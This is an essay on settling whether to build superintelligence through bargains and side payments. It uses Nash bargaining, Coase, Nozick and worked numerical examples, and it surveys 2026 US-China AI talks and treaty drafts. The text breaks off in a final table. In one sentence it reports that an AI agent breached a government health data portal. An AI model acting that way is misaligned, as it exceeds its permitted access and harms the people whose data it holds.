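# Bargaining over whether to build superintelligence, with compensation for those who object

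## What a bargain offers that a yes-or-no decision does not

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and people and governments disagree about whether it should be built. One way to settle the matter is a verdict, a single collective decision to build or not to build that binds everyone, including those who disagree. Another is a bargain, which each party accepts because it prefers the terms to having no deal. The terms might slow development or attach conditions to it, and might include payment to those who would rather it stopped.

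The argument for building superintelligence starts with the size of the potential benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes a race, cites a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling of AI would probably squeeze a century of technological progress into ten years. Governments also see a strategic advantage. Some writers hold that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks). Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to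 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind, so his statement covers far more than the systems in dispute.

Some of those who want delay run AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urges the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but stops short of asking for a slowdown. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further and asked for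 a prohibition until stated conditions were met. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, comes closest to unconditional opposition. In November 2026 she called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and she named no condition for lifting the ban in the words VOA quotes.

### Three sources of objection

People can object to superintelligence for very different reasons. Some just think it is more dangerous than the builders do. Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model of two competing AI firms shows how much the estimate of danger alone can matter. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently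 end their profits.

In the simplest case, that risk is a constant λ per year and two equally advanced firms start level with safety. If both race forever, each is worth 1/(r − d + λ) times its current yearly profit, where r is its discount rate and d is the growth rate of profit when both develop at full speed. If both keep level with safety, which advances at a fraction g of full speed, they run no risk and each is worth 1/(r − gd) times its current yearly profit. If, for illustration, r is 15 per cent, d is 10 per cent and g is one half, keeping level with safety makes each firm worth 10 times its current yearly profit. Racing makes it worth about 14.3 times if the yearly risk is 2 per cent and about 7.7 times if it is 8 per cent, and the two policies are worth the same at 5 per cent. Two executives with the same profits at stake and the same patience would therefore favour opposite policies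 if one put the yearly risk at 2 per cent and the other at 8.

Other objections depend on who gains and who bears the risk. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also counted the losses to society. Countries can likewise differ in what they gain and risk. In 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A country in Australia's position could accept every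 American estimate of the danger and still object that it suffers the accidents while the investment stays in the United States. Some opposition to slowing down also concerns who gains, as critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

Moral objections to building superintelligence do not depend on an accident. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang wants the technology developed differently, and Meta is one of the companies developing it. Someone stricter could take the same principle as a reason never to build it. On this view, it would be wrong for humans to give up governing themselves even if a superintelligence governed well and harmed nobody.

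Many objections will come from more than one of these sources, which makes it harder to know what would satisfy the people or countries that raise them. Better evidence could persuade a person who fears an accident. It would not satisfy a country that would bear the risk without receiving the income, but a payment might. Evidence and payment may both fail to satisfy a person who rejects the handover on principle. The later sections test each instrument of a bargain against all three sources of objection.

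### Where votes and deliberation stop

A vote gives each voter the same weight, whether that voter stands to lose a little or everything. Suppose that ten countries vote on whether to build. Six expect to gain 10 each, in some agreed unit, and four expect to lose 5 each. Building wins by six to four. It would still win if the six expected to gain only 1 each, although the losses would total 20 and the gains only 6. If building required everyone's consent, the six would have to win over the other four. With gains of 10, they could do so by contributing 4 each, enough to pay each of the four 6, and all ten would come out ahead. With gains of 1, they could not afford a payment that the four would accept. A majority that can outvote the rest has no need to pay them, which gives the countries it overrules good reason to reopen the question or obstruct the project. If the vote goes against building,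 a country in the minority that has the engineers and the chips may build anyway.

Deliberation can change beliefs, so it helps most where people disagree about the danger. Even there, the evidence may not settle the question. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, and report that specialists disagree over whether superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. But even if deliberation led everyone to agree on the yearly probability of disaster, say 3 per cent, they could still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because their interests and values differ. A firm that would collect the profits would still want something different from a country that would get only the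 risk, and agreeing on the figure would not settle whether humans ought to hand over the running of their societies.

### Compromise and consensus

The parties can strike a bargain without resolving any of this, as long as each prefers the terms to the default, which is what happens if they reach no deal. The builder is the party that wants superintelligence developed, and the objector, often a nation, is the party that does not want it, or does not want it yet. Either may offer the other a side payment, which is money or another good given in return for consent or restraint. Compensation is a narrower term for a payment meant to leave a party no worse off, by its own judgement, than it would otherwise have been. In the example of the ten countries, 5 units to each of the four would have been compensation, and the sixth unit gave them a reason to want the deal. Parties may also engage in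 moral trade, the subject of Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), by exchanging concessions that are worth exchanging only because their moral views differ.

Such a negotiation normally produces a compromise, in which each side accepts less than it wanted, rather than a consensus, in which all agree on what ought to be done. Ord cites a related distinction by the political philosopher John Rawls between a modus vivendi, which the parties enter for instrumental reasons, and an overlapping consensus, in which they collaborate "for the right reasons". Ord's example of a modus vivendi is a utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism on quite different grounds.

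A deal over superintelligence would usually be a modus vivendi, a practical arrangement between parties that disagree. An objector that accepted slower development and a payment might still think the whole project a mistake, and would have reason to leave the deal if changed circumstances made leaving worthwhile. That is a weakness, but because the deal doesn't require agreement, negotiators can start before anyone is persuaded about the danger or the moral question, which may take longer than developing the technology.

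Sometimes the parties do not disagree. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which either racing or pacing can sustain itself. A firm races if it expects its rival to race and holds back at the safety threshold if it expects its rival to do the same, although both do better when both hold back. An agreement between such firms would mainly have to settle what each expects of the other. This is the easiest case, and it no longer applies once one firm believes the risk is low enough to make racing worthwhile.

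### The situation at the end of 2026

Governments reached several agreements about AI in 2026, most of them on how to manage the technology while companies continue to develop it. In the United States, the Trump administration has an AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two sides met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies promised to have their own staff and an outside auditor oversee the safety of their models by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The terms the White House announced do not include a limit on what the companies build.

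Talks between the United States and China have moved faster than they had for years, though after little earlier progress. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed until Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry confirmed a first round in September, held within the two countries' trade talks, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for communication about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

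The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agenda is narrower than the name suggests. Experts told VOA to expect a mechanism for notifying incidents and no discussion of comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, pointed out that to set this up, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

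After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor compliance. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua did report that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both accounts are right, the leaders found a narrow point on which they already agreed. Bessent described no concession by either side and said the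 agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

Both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the agenda might include common definitions of serious risk and rules on which incidents to report and how quickly. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice, which matters to nations that have no leading AI company and no seat at the talks.

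The terms that Washington and Beijing have announced include no offer of compensation and no request for it. Yet each government has things that the other values, and advanced chips are the plainest example. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to them, including its access to rented computing power in data centres abroad. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop the run of new export controls. In principle, Washington could ease those controls in return for restraint or common safety rules.

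Such an exchange faces obstacles. Global Times reports that Trump intends to keep the restrictions, though he concedes that China will then develop its own chips. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can obtain under licence, so offering more of them would give China little. In May Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested to AFP that keeping chip exports for separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. He may be right, but a bargain depends on trading things that the parties value differently, and that is harder when those things are discussed in separate meetings.

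The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as calling a "grand bargain" on AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear, because the US is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up gives up more by agreeing to stop, so it would want more compensation, while one that expects to stay ahead has less reason to offer it.

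## How the default decides whether a deal exists and who pays

How much a government would ask for its own restraint, or offer for another's, depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail (the default). An objector could demand little compensation if it expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway, but a lot if nobody could build without its agreement. Negotiators therefore need some idea of the default before they can tell whether a deal is worth having.

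Ord proposes looking for a deal by listing everything the two parties could do, separately or together, and giving each option two numbers, one for how much each party values it. A party will refuse any option it ranks below the default, so only the options that both rank above it remain. Some of these are still wasteful, because another option is better for one party and at least as good for the other. Removing the wasteful options leaves the deals worth discussing. Which of them the parties choose depends on how they negotiate, which Ord leaves to bargaining theory.

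### Dividing the gain

The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. If an option is worth x to one and y to the other, and the default is worth a and b, their gains are x − a and y − b. He proved that under a few conditions they would settle on the option that maximises the product of the gains, (x − a)(y − b).

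Nash set four conditions on the agreement two bargainers reach. They never settle for an option if another would be better for both. They gain equally if the situation looks the same from both sides. Taking away options they would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. The scale used to measure each person's satisfaction is arbitrary, so doubling all of one person's numbers does not change which option the two choose.

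Nash first rescales both sets of numbers so that the option with the largest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. Because the parties can draw lots between options, no available option gives them gains adding up to more than 2. Nash can therefore enclose all the options in a larger, symmetrical set whose best equal outcome is a gain of 1 each. Two equally skilled people would choose that outcome from the larger set, and by the condition on unchosen options they would still choose it from the original one.

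If the parties can transfer money freely and value it equally, they pick the option with the largest total and split the joint surplus equally, because an equal split maximizes the product of their gains. When the surplus is 50 and one party takes g, the product is g(50 − g). An equal split gives 25 × 25 = 625, a split of 30 and 20 gives 600, and the product keeps falling as the shares grow more unequal. Without money, the gains can differ widely. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings, and at the solution Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale.

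Nash confined this theory to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Two traders who fail to agree, for example, keep what they own. But a builder may be able to expose an objector to danger without the objector's consent. If they fail to agree, superintelligence may or may not be built, and the formula doesn't determine which outcome to use as the default.

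### The same policy at two prices

Suppose that one builder and one objector can choose between never building, building now, and staged development, in which a review precedes each further step. Never building is worth zero to both. The builder values building now at 100 and staged development at 70, because it loses something by waiting. The objector values building now at −80 and staged development at −20. In this invented example, the objector fears a rushed project much more than one it can inspect. Staged development has the largest total value, 50, compared with 20 for building now.

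If the default is never to build, the builder would gain 70 from staged development and the objector would lose 20. The joint surplus is 50, so each should end up 25 ahead, and the builder pays the objector 45. If the default is to build now, the builder would lose 30 from moving to staged development and the objector would gain 60. The joint surplus is 30, so each should end up 15 ahead. The objector pays the builder 45, of which 30 covers the builder's loss and 15 is the builder's share of the surplus.

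| | Default: never build | Default: build now |
|---|---|---|
| Policy agreed | Staged development | Staged development |
| Joint surplus | 50 | 30 |
| Payment | Builder pays 45 | Objector pays 45 |
| Builder's final position | 25 | 115 |
| Objector's final position | 25 | −65 |

Without a side payment, neither default would allow a deal. An objector with the power to refuse would turn down staged development, which is worth −20 to it, and a builder free to go ahead would not give up 30 units without compensation. With payments, both defaults lead to the same policy, but changing the default moves 90 units from one party to the other. Two governments could agree on staged development and on every number in the example, yet still disagree about whether the builder has a right to build unless paid to wait, or the objector has a right to be kept out of danger unless paid to accept it.

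The default can also decide whether there is any deal at all. Suppose the objector values both staged development and building now at −80. If the default is never building, the builder gains 70 from staged development but would have to pay at least 80 for it, so that deal fails. The builder gains 100 from building now, so it could still pay between 80 and 100 to do that, and staging no longer reduces the compensation the objector requires. If the objector instead values building now at −120, that deal fails too, because the objector would require more than the builder gains, and nothing gets built.

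If the default is instead to build, the same objector could offer the builder between 100 and 120 never to build. If it could not raise 100, it could pay between 30 and 40 for staged development, which it likes much less. Two objectors with the same fears might therefore end up with different policies because one is richer.

### Guessing at the default

In practice nobody knows the default for certain. With the original numbers, suppose both parties believe that if talks fail, the builder will build at once with probability q and otherwise never build. The default is then worth 100q to the builder and −80q to the objector. To split the surplus equally, the builder pays the objector 45 − 90q, or the objector pays the builder if this figure is negative. If q is 0.5, the payment is zero. The default is then worth 50 to the builder and −40 to the objector, so staged development, at 70 and −20,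 leaves each of them 20 better off without a payment.

This works only if their guesses are close. A builder that puts the chance of going ahead at 90 per cent would want at least 20 to develop in stages, but an objector that puts it at 30 per cent would pay at most 4. Chris McGuire's remark that the United States is ahead while China believes it can catch up suggests a disagreement of this sort, since each may expect to do well without a deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise notes that what states want from an agreement may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up.

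When two states can both build, the default depends on what each expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard and works out how each would respond to the other as the risk and the capability gap vary. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when their capabilities are nearly equal. Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two states may race even though both would prefer a mutual pause. Both could then gain from a pause without either compensating the other. At a high enough risk, a state would pause even if its rival did not. If the rival knows this, the state can hardly demand payment for pausing.

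The default also changes over time. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could in principle promise, before either has won, that the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. If controlling everything were worth only twice as much as controlling a fifth, for example, the gamble would be worth 40 per cent as much as the guarantee. Once one country has superintelligence, its default is to keep everything and it no longer has an incentive to share, so any earlier promise would have to hold without that incentive.

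Those who want a prohibition usually make a claim about what the default ought to be. The prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to implement such a prohibition, which could postpone superintelligence for decades. Under the treaty, anyone who wanted to build would first have to satisfy the rest of the world. But governments would have to sign it while companies were still building, so the treaty would itself be a bargain made under today's default, which allows building. A builder that believed it was entitled to build could ask for payment before it signed.

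### Coase on who should pay

The economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) why the policy can stay the same when the payer changes. He described a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd raises the annual crop damage from $3 to $6. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he must pay the farmer the extra $3 for keeping the third steer. If he is not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, and he loses that payment if he keeps the third. The third steer costs him $3 in either case, so he makes the same decision about it, and only the distribution of wealth between the two men changes.

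Coase also objected to treating one side as the cause of the harm. In another of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor at work. Stopping the machines would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, and Coase thought we should avoid the more serious harm. In the superintelligence example, a ban would likewise cost the builder 100, and it might deprive other people of medical advances. Someone who thinks that nobody may endanger others without permission would reject treating both sides alike, whichever harm was greater.

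Coase's result assumes that making deals costs nothing and that it is clear at the outset who is liable for damage, because people cannot trade rights until they know who has them. He stated both assumptions openly and did not claim that real bargaining is free. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that the four opening sections of Coase's article, the ones that attracted economists, fill only seven and a half of its 44 pages. The legal cases he discussed next look more rational once you allow for the costs of making deals.

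Neither assumption fits superintelligence well. A worldwide deal would involve nearly 200 governments, and the cost of negotiating with all of them could use up a small surplus. A judge can tell the farmer and the cattle-raiser which of them is liable before they bargain, but no treaty settles whether a state may build superintelligence over another's objection.

### The price of accepting a harm

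Coase's result also requires that objectors value a danger the same whether they would pay to avoid it or be paid to accept it. People often demand more to accept a danger than they would pay to avoid it, partly because their wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) compared studies that asked for both amounts for the same good. On average, people wanted about 3.3 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, and about 6.2 times as much for environmental goods. The gap was wider for public goods than for ordinary private ones, and hypothetical questions did not fully explain it.

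In the worked example, the objector would pay 20 to avoid staged development, but it might demand three times as much, 60, to accept it. With never building as the default, the builder would then have to offer at least 60 out of its gain of 70. The surplus would shrink from 50 to 10, and the payment would rise from 45 to 65. If the objector demanded six times as much, 120, there would be no deal and nobody would build. With building now as the default, the objector would pay instead, and it could still buy staged development for 45. So if the objector demanded 120, the default would determine the policy as well as who pays.

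These ratios come from individuals valuing goods, and governments may behave differently. Tunçel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps in more recent studies, where the method gave people a reason to answer truthfully, and where people had experience of valuing the good, which nobody has with superintelligence. A negotiator also could not work out what an objector would demand by asking what they would pay and multiplying by three. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries, with real money at stake, and found that the two amounts were at best weakly correlated, so the people who would pay most to avoid a risk may not be those who would demand most to accept it.

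Cost-benefit analysis usually relies on the Kaldor–Hicks test, which economists developed in the late 1930s. A project passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In a choice between building now and never building, building now passes because the builder's gain of 100 exceeds the objector's loss of 80. The objector receives nothing and is left at −80. If compensation were required, the builder would have to pay at least 80, and the objector could refuse if it thought its loss had been underestimated.

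Under the test's counterpart, a project fails if the losers could pay the winners enough to abandon it. The two versions can conflict when the amount an objector would accept to allow a project differs from the amount it would pay to prevent it. Suppose a builder expects to gain 100 from building now. If the objector would demand 240 to accept this, the builder cannot compensate it, and the project fails the first version. If the same objector would pay only 80 to prevent the project, it cannot buy out the builder, and the project passes the second version. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, concludes that when gains and losses fall on different people, it is more useful to ask directly whether the benefits to some justify the harms to others than to argue about valuation methods. Builders and objectors disagree about that question, but actual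 payment at least gives the objector a say in the answer.

### Nozick on imposing and forbidding risk

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked who ought to hold the right in the first place. In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he starts from the premise that each person's rights form a boundary that others may cross with that person's consent. He then considers whether others may cross it without consent if they pay full compensation.

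Nozick rejects this as a general rule, partly because it would give all the gains from the exchange to the person who crosses the boundary. A builder that imposed staged development and then paid the objector 20 would compensate the objector in full and keep the entire surplus of 50. If the builder needed consent first, the objector could expect 45. Nozick calls the negotiated sum "market compensation" and thinks the best way to discover it is to let the parties negotiate.

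Nozick also allows a society to prohibit acts that people would fear even if they were guaranteed compensation. He imagines telling a man that someone may break his arm in the next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. The man would still spend the month nervous. Many others living under such a rule would be afraid too, but would receive nothing because their arms were never broken. Nozick adds that some injuries may be beyond compensation and that the person responsible may not have the money.

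Yet Nozick does not require consent for everything. If he did, people would have to worry about punishment for every accident, and sometimes no one can tell in advance who the victim will be. So he would let people act first and compensate the victims later if the act does not spread fear and getting consent beforehand would be impossible or very expensive. The benefits must also be great enough, although he admits he has no precise rule for how great.

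It is harder to decide whether an act violates someone's rights when it only might harm them. If stealing a penny violates a right, a small chance of a larger harm may violate one too, but Nozick finds no principled way to set the minimum chance. He considers prohibiting the risky act, allowing it if the person responsible pays those who are actually harmed, or allowing it if that person pays everyone who bears the risk. People paid for bearing the risk could pool the money to compensate those who are harmed.

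The case for acting first and paying compensation later is weak for superintelligence. A builder cannot ask every person on Earth for consent, but it can identify the governments concerned and ask them. Many people fear the project. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and no builder could compensate anyone after extinction. If the danger is anywhere near that large, Nozick's premises require either prohibiting the project or paying everyone exposed in advance, so the proper default is never to build without agreement. The premises do not specify how large the danger has to be, so two executives who put the yearly risk at 2 per cent and 8 per cent could accept all of them and still disagree about whether they apply.

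Nozick also considers what people owe to those whose risky activities they forbid. His example is a driver with epilepsy. Stopping him from driving makes others safer, but he might never have hurt anyone, and he now has to pay for taxis. Because driving is an ordinary and important part of life where he lives, Nozick thinks the people made safer should compensate him for his disadvantage. On Nozick's view, people owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process if he has other profitable ways to work.

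Nozick's principle of compensation covers only disadvantages relative to a normal situation, so someone can lose money from a prohibition without being disadvantaged in this sense. He argues that people may have a right to forbid an activity on condition that they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. This is his answer to the objection that they either have a right to forbid it and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it. If the added safety is worth less to them than the compensation they would owe, they will not pay, and the activity will rightly continue.

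Nozick also limits what a person can charge for refraining from an activity. Buying a neighbour's silence or restraint may leave the buyer no better off than if the neighbour did not exist. If the buyer gains only a lower chance of having his rights violated, Nozick thinks the seller may claim compensation for the disadvantages this causes him, but not a share of the surplus. He would give even less to someone who takes up an activity only to be paid to stop.

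With building as the default, the objector had to pay 45 for staged development. Nozick's argument removes the 15 that is the builder's share of the surplus, and probably much of the remaining 30. An AI company that could not build superintelligence could still sell other AI products, and its competitors would face the same ban, so it looks more like the manufacturer than the driver with epilepsy. A business that lost AI tools it already relied on would have a stronger claim, so a ban on all advanced development could require more compensation than a ban on superintelligence alone. So might a treaty that let American companies keep systems that other countries could not develop. But Nozick wrote about individuals, and a normal situation is harder to define for states.

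Not everyone who starts from natural rights accepts this reasoning. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's wider case for the state fails at every step, and that a central problem is that he treats rights as restricted rather than absolute. If a right against being endangered were absolute, compensating an objector would not make it permissible to build without its consent, though the objector could still choose to sell that consent.

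### Whether bargaining rewards the strong

In the example, a builder that can go ahead without permission finishes 90 units better off than one that needs it. The builder has done nothing to deserve those 90 units, and the party in danger has to pay them. Wealth matters too, since a poor country that fears losing everything may be able to offer less than a rich country with a minor complaint. Real negotiators are also unequal in ways that Nash assumed away. Coase acknowledged that when a range of payments would suit both sides, the amount depends on how shrewdly each bargains.

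Both sides' consent may not be enough to justify the deal. Warren says that virtually all natural-rights theorists accept that clear-headed, informed consent can permit what would otherwise violate a person's rights. But he also mentions a reading of John Rawls on which morally relevant consent cannot exist between parties with certain kinds of unequal power. An objector that pays 45 because it would otherwise be left at −80 has chosen the better of two outcomes, but on that reading its choice does little to justify either. The principle of consent that Warren states also covers only the individuals who give it, and a government may accept the money while some of its citizens do not want to bear the risk.

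Defenders of bargaining can reply that votes and deliberation also depend on power. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on members' financial quotas. Somebody also has to decide who may vote and on what question. Deliberation favours those with expert staff and private information, and AI companies know far more about their own systems than most governments do. Countries without a leading AI company have no seat in the US-China dialogue, however good their arguments are.

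That is true, but it does not show that all three are equally unfair. A rule of one country, one vote gives weak and strong states equal formal weight, whereas in a bargain any inequality in the default directly affects the price. But a weak state with a secure right to refuse can do better in a bargain than in a vote. In the example, it would receive 45 for accepting staged development, while a majority that outvoted it would owe it nothing. Much of the unfairness therefore comes from letting the ability to build determine the default. Governments could in principle reduce that unfairness by agreeing first that nobody may impose a serious risk without consent.

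They would have to make that rule effective. If the builder could ignore a declared right of refusal, the objector would still be at −80 when talks failed, and might still do best to pay.

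## Staged and conditional development

In the examples so far, each party knew what every policy was worth to it, and they bargained over who should pay. Often, though, the parties disagree about how dangerous development is, and a conditional clause may then help more than payment. Such a clause permits the next step of development only if the system passes a stated test. A builder that is sure its system is safe and an objector that thinks it dangerous can both sign this clause, because the builder expects the system to pass and the objector expects it to fail.

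### Contingent contracts

Negotiation theorists call an agreement whose terms depend on a later event a contingent contract. Howard Raiffa discussed such contracts in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), and David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), treated differences in forecasts as a source of joint gain. For example, the owner of a company may see an 80 per cent chance that next year's sales will reach a certain target, while a possible buyer sees a 20 per cent chance. They don't need to agree on the forecast, because the buyer can promise an extra $5 million if sales reach the target. The owner values that promise at $4 million, and the buyer expects it to cost $1 million. If the owner cuts the basic price by $2 million in return, both expect to gain.

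This works only if the buyer and the owner can both observe the sales figures and neither can rig them. A buyer who takes over the company might delay sales until the year is over. The buyer should also ask why the owner is so confident, since the owner knows the business better. An objector should be cautious for the same reason, because an AI company that offers to stake its project on a test may already have run the test in private.

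### A safety test with numbers

Suppose a builder puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent if it builds now, and an objector puts it at 40 per cent. They agree on a safety test that the system must pass before the builder goes ahead. The builder thinks the system has a 95 per cent chance of passing. The objector thinks it has a 30 per cent chance, but would lower its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent if the system passed.

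By its own estimate, the builder gives up only a 5 per cent chance of building. The objector's estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 40 per cent to 1.5 per cent, because a catastrophe would now require a pass (30 per cent) followed by a disaster (5 per cent). The objector's figures also imply a 55 per cent chance of catastrophe if building went ahead after a failure, since 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 55 = 40.

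The builder may lose even less than it seems to. If it puts the danger at 1 per cent after a pass, its overall estimate of 2 per cent implies a danger of 21 per cent after a failure. At that level of danger, it might not want to go ahead even if it were free to.

In the earlier example, building now was worth 100 to the builder and −80 to the objector. The −80 could stand for a 40 per cent chance of losing 200. The clause cuts the objector's expected loss from 80 to 3, a gain of 77, and leaves the builder about 5 worse off than if it built now. If the default is to build now, the objector could pay the builder anything between 5 and 77 for the clause, and splitting the surplus equally makes the payment 41. If the default is never to build, the clause is worth 95 to the builder and −3 to the objector, and an equal split has the builder pay 49. Who pays still depends on the default, but both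 sides give up far less than they did under staged development in the earlier example, where the builder gave up 30 and the objector 20.

These gains depend on each party's own estimate of how likely a pass is, and the two estimates cannot both be right. At least one party will probably come to regret the clause and may then want to escape it.

The clause's value to an objector also depends on how far a pass would change the objector's mind. Take an objector that would still put the danger at 40 per cent after a pass, because it thinks the test measures the wrong thing. If it expects the system to pass, the clause is worth nothing to it, since building will go ahead at the same risk as before. If it gives the system only a 30 per cent chance of passing, the overall risk falls to 12 per cent, but only because the clause may block the project. A lottery with a 30 per cent chance of permission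 would reduce the risk by the same amount. If the system passed, the objector would face the original danger, having promised not to object. A pass would not satisfy people who object on principle or because of who gains, either.

The parties must also decide how hard to make the test. An easy test puts almost no burden on the builder, but the objector learns little from it. A very hard test may block a system that both would have accepted. The table compares two such tests with the original, assuming that the default is to build now.

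| | Easy test | Original test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's estimate of a pass | 99% | 95% | 70% |
| Objector's estimate of a pass | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Objector's estimate of the danger after a pass | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| Objector's estimate of the danger under the clause | 28% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Builder's loss | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Objector's gain | 24 | 77 | 79.6 |
| Joint surplus | 23 | 72 | 49.6 |

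An objector that could dictate the test would choose the hard one, even though that choice gives the objector only 2.6 more than the original test would and leaves the builder 25 worse off. If the parties can pay each other, the original test gives them the largest total to share.

### Four sets of terms

No government has announced a clause of this kind for superintelligence, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. The shortest is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield,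 Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and based a Conditional AI Safety Treaty on them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced the newest proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the timetable, as summarised in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

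| | What it halts | What it permits | Who judges | What lifts the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Other AI | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
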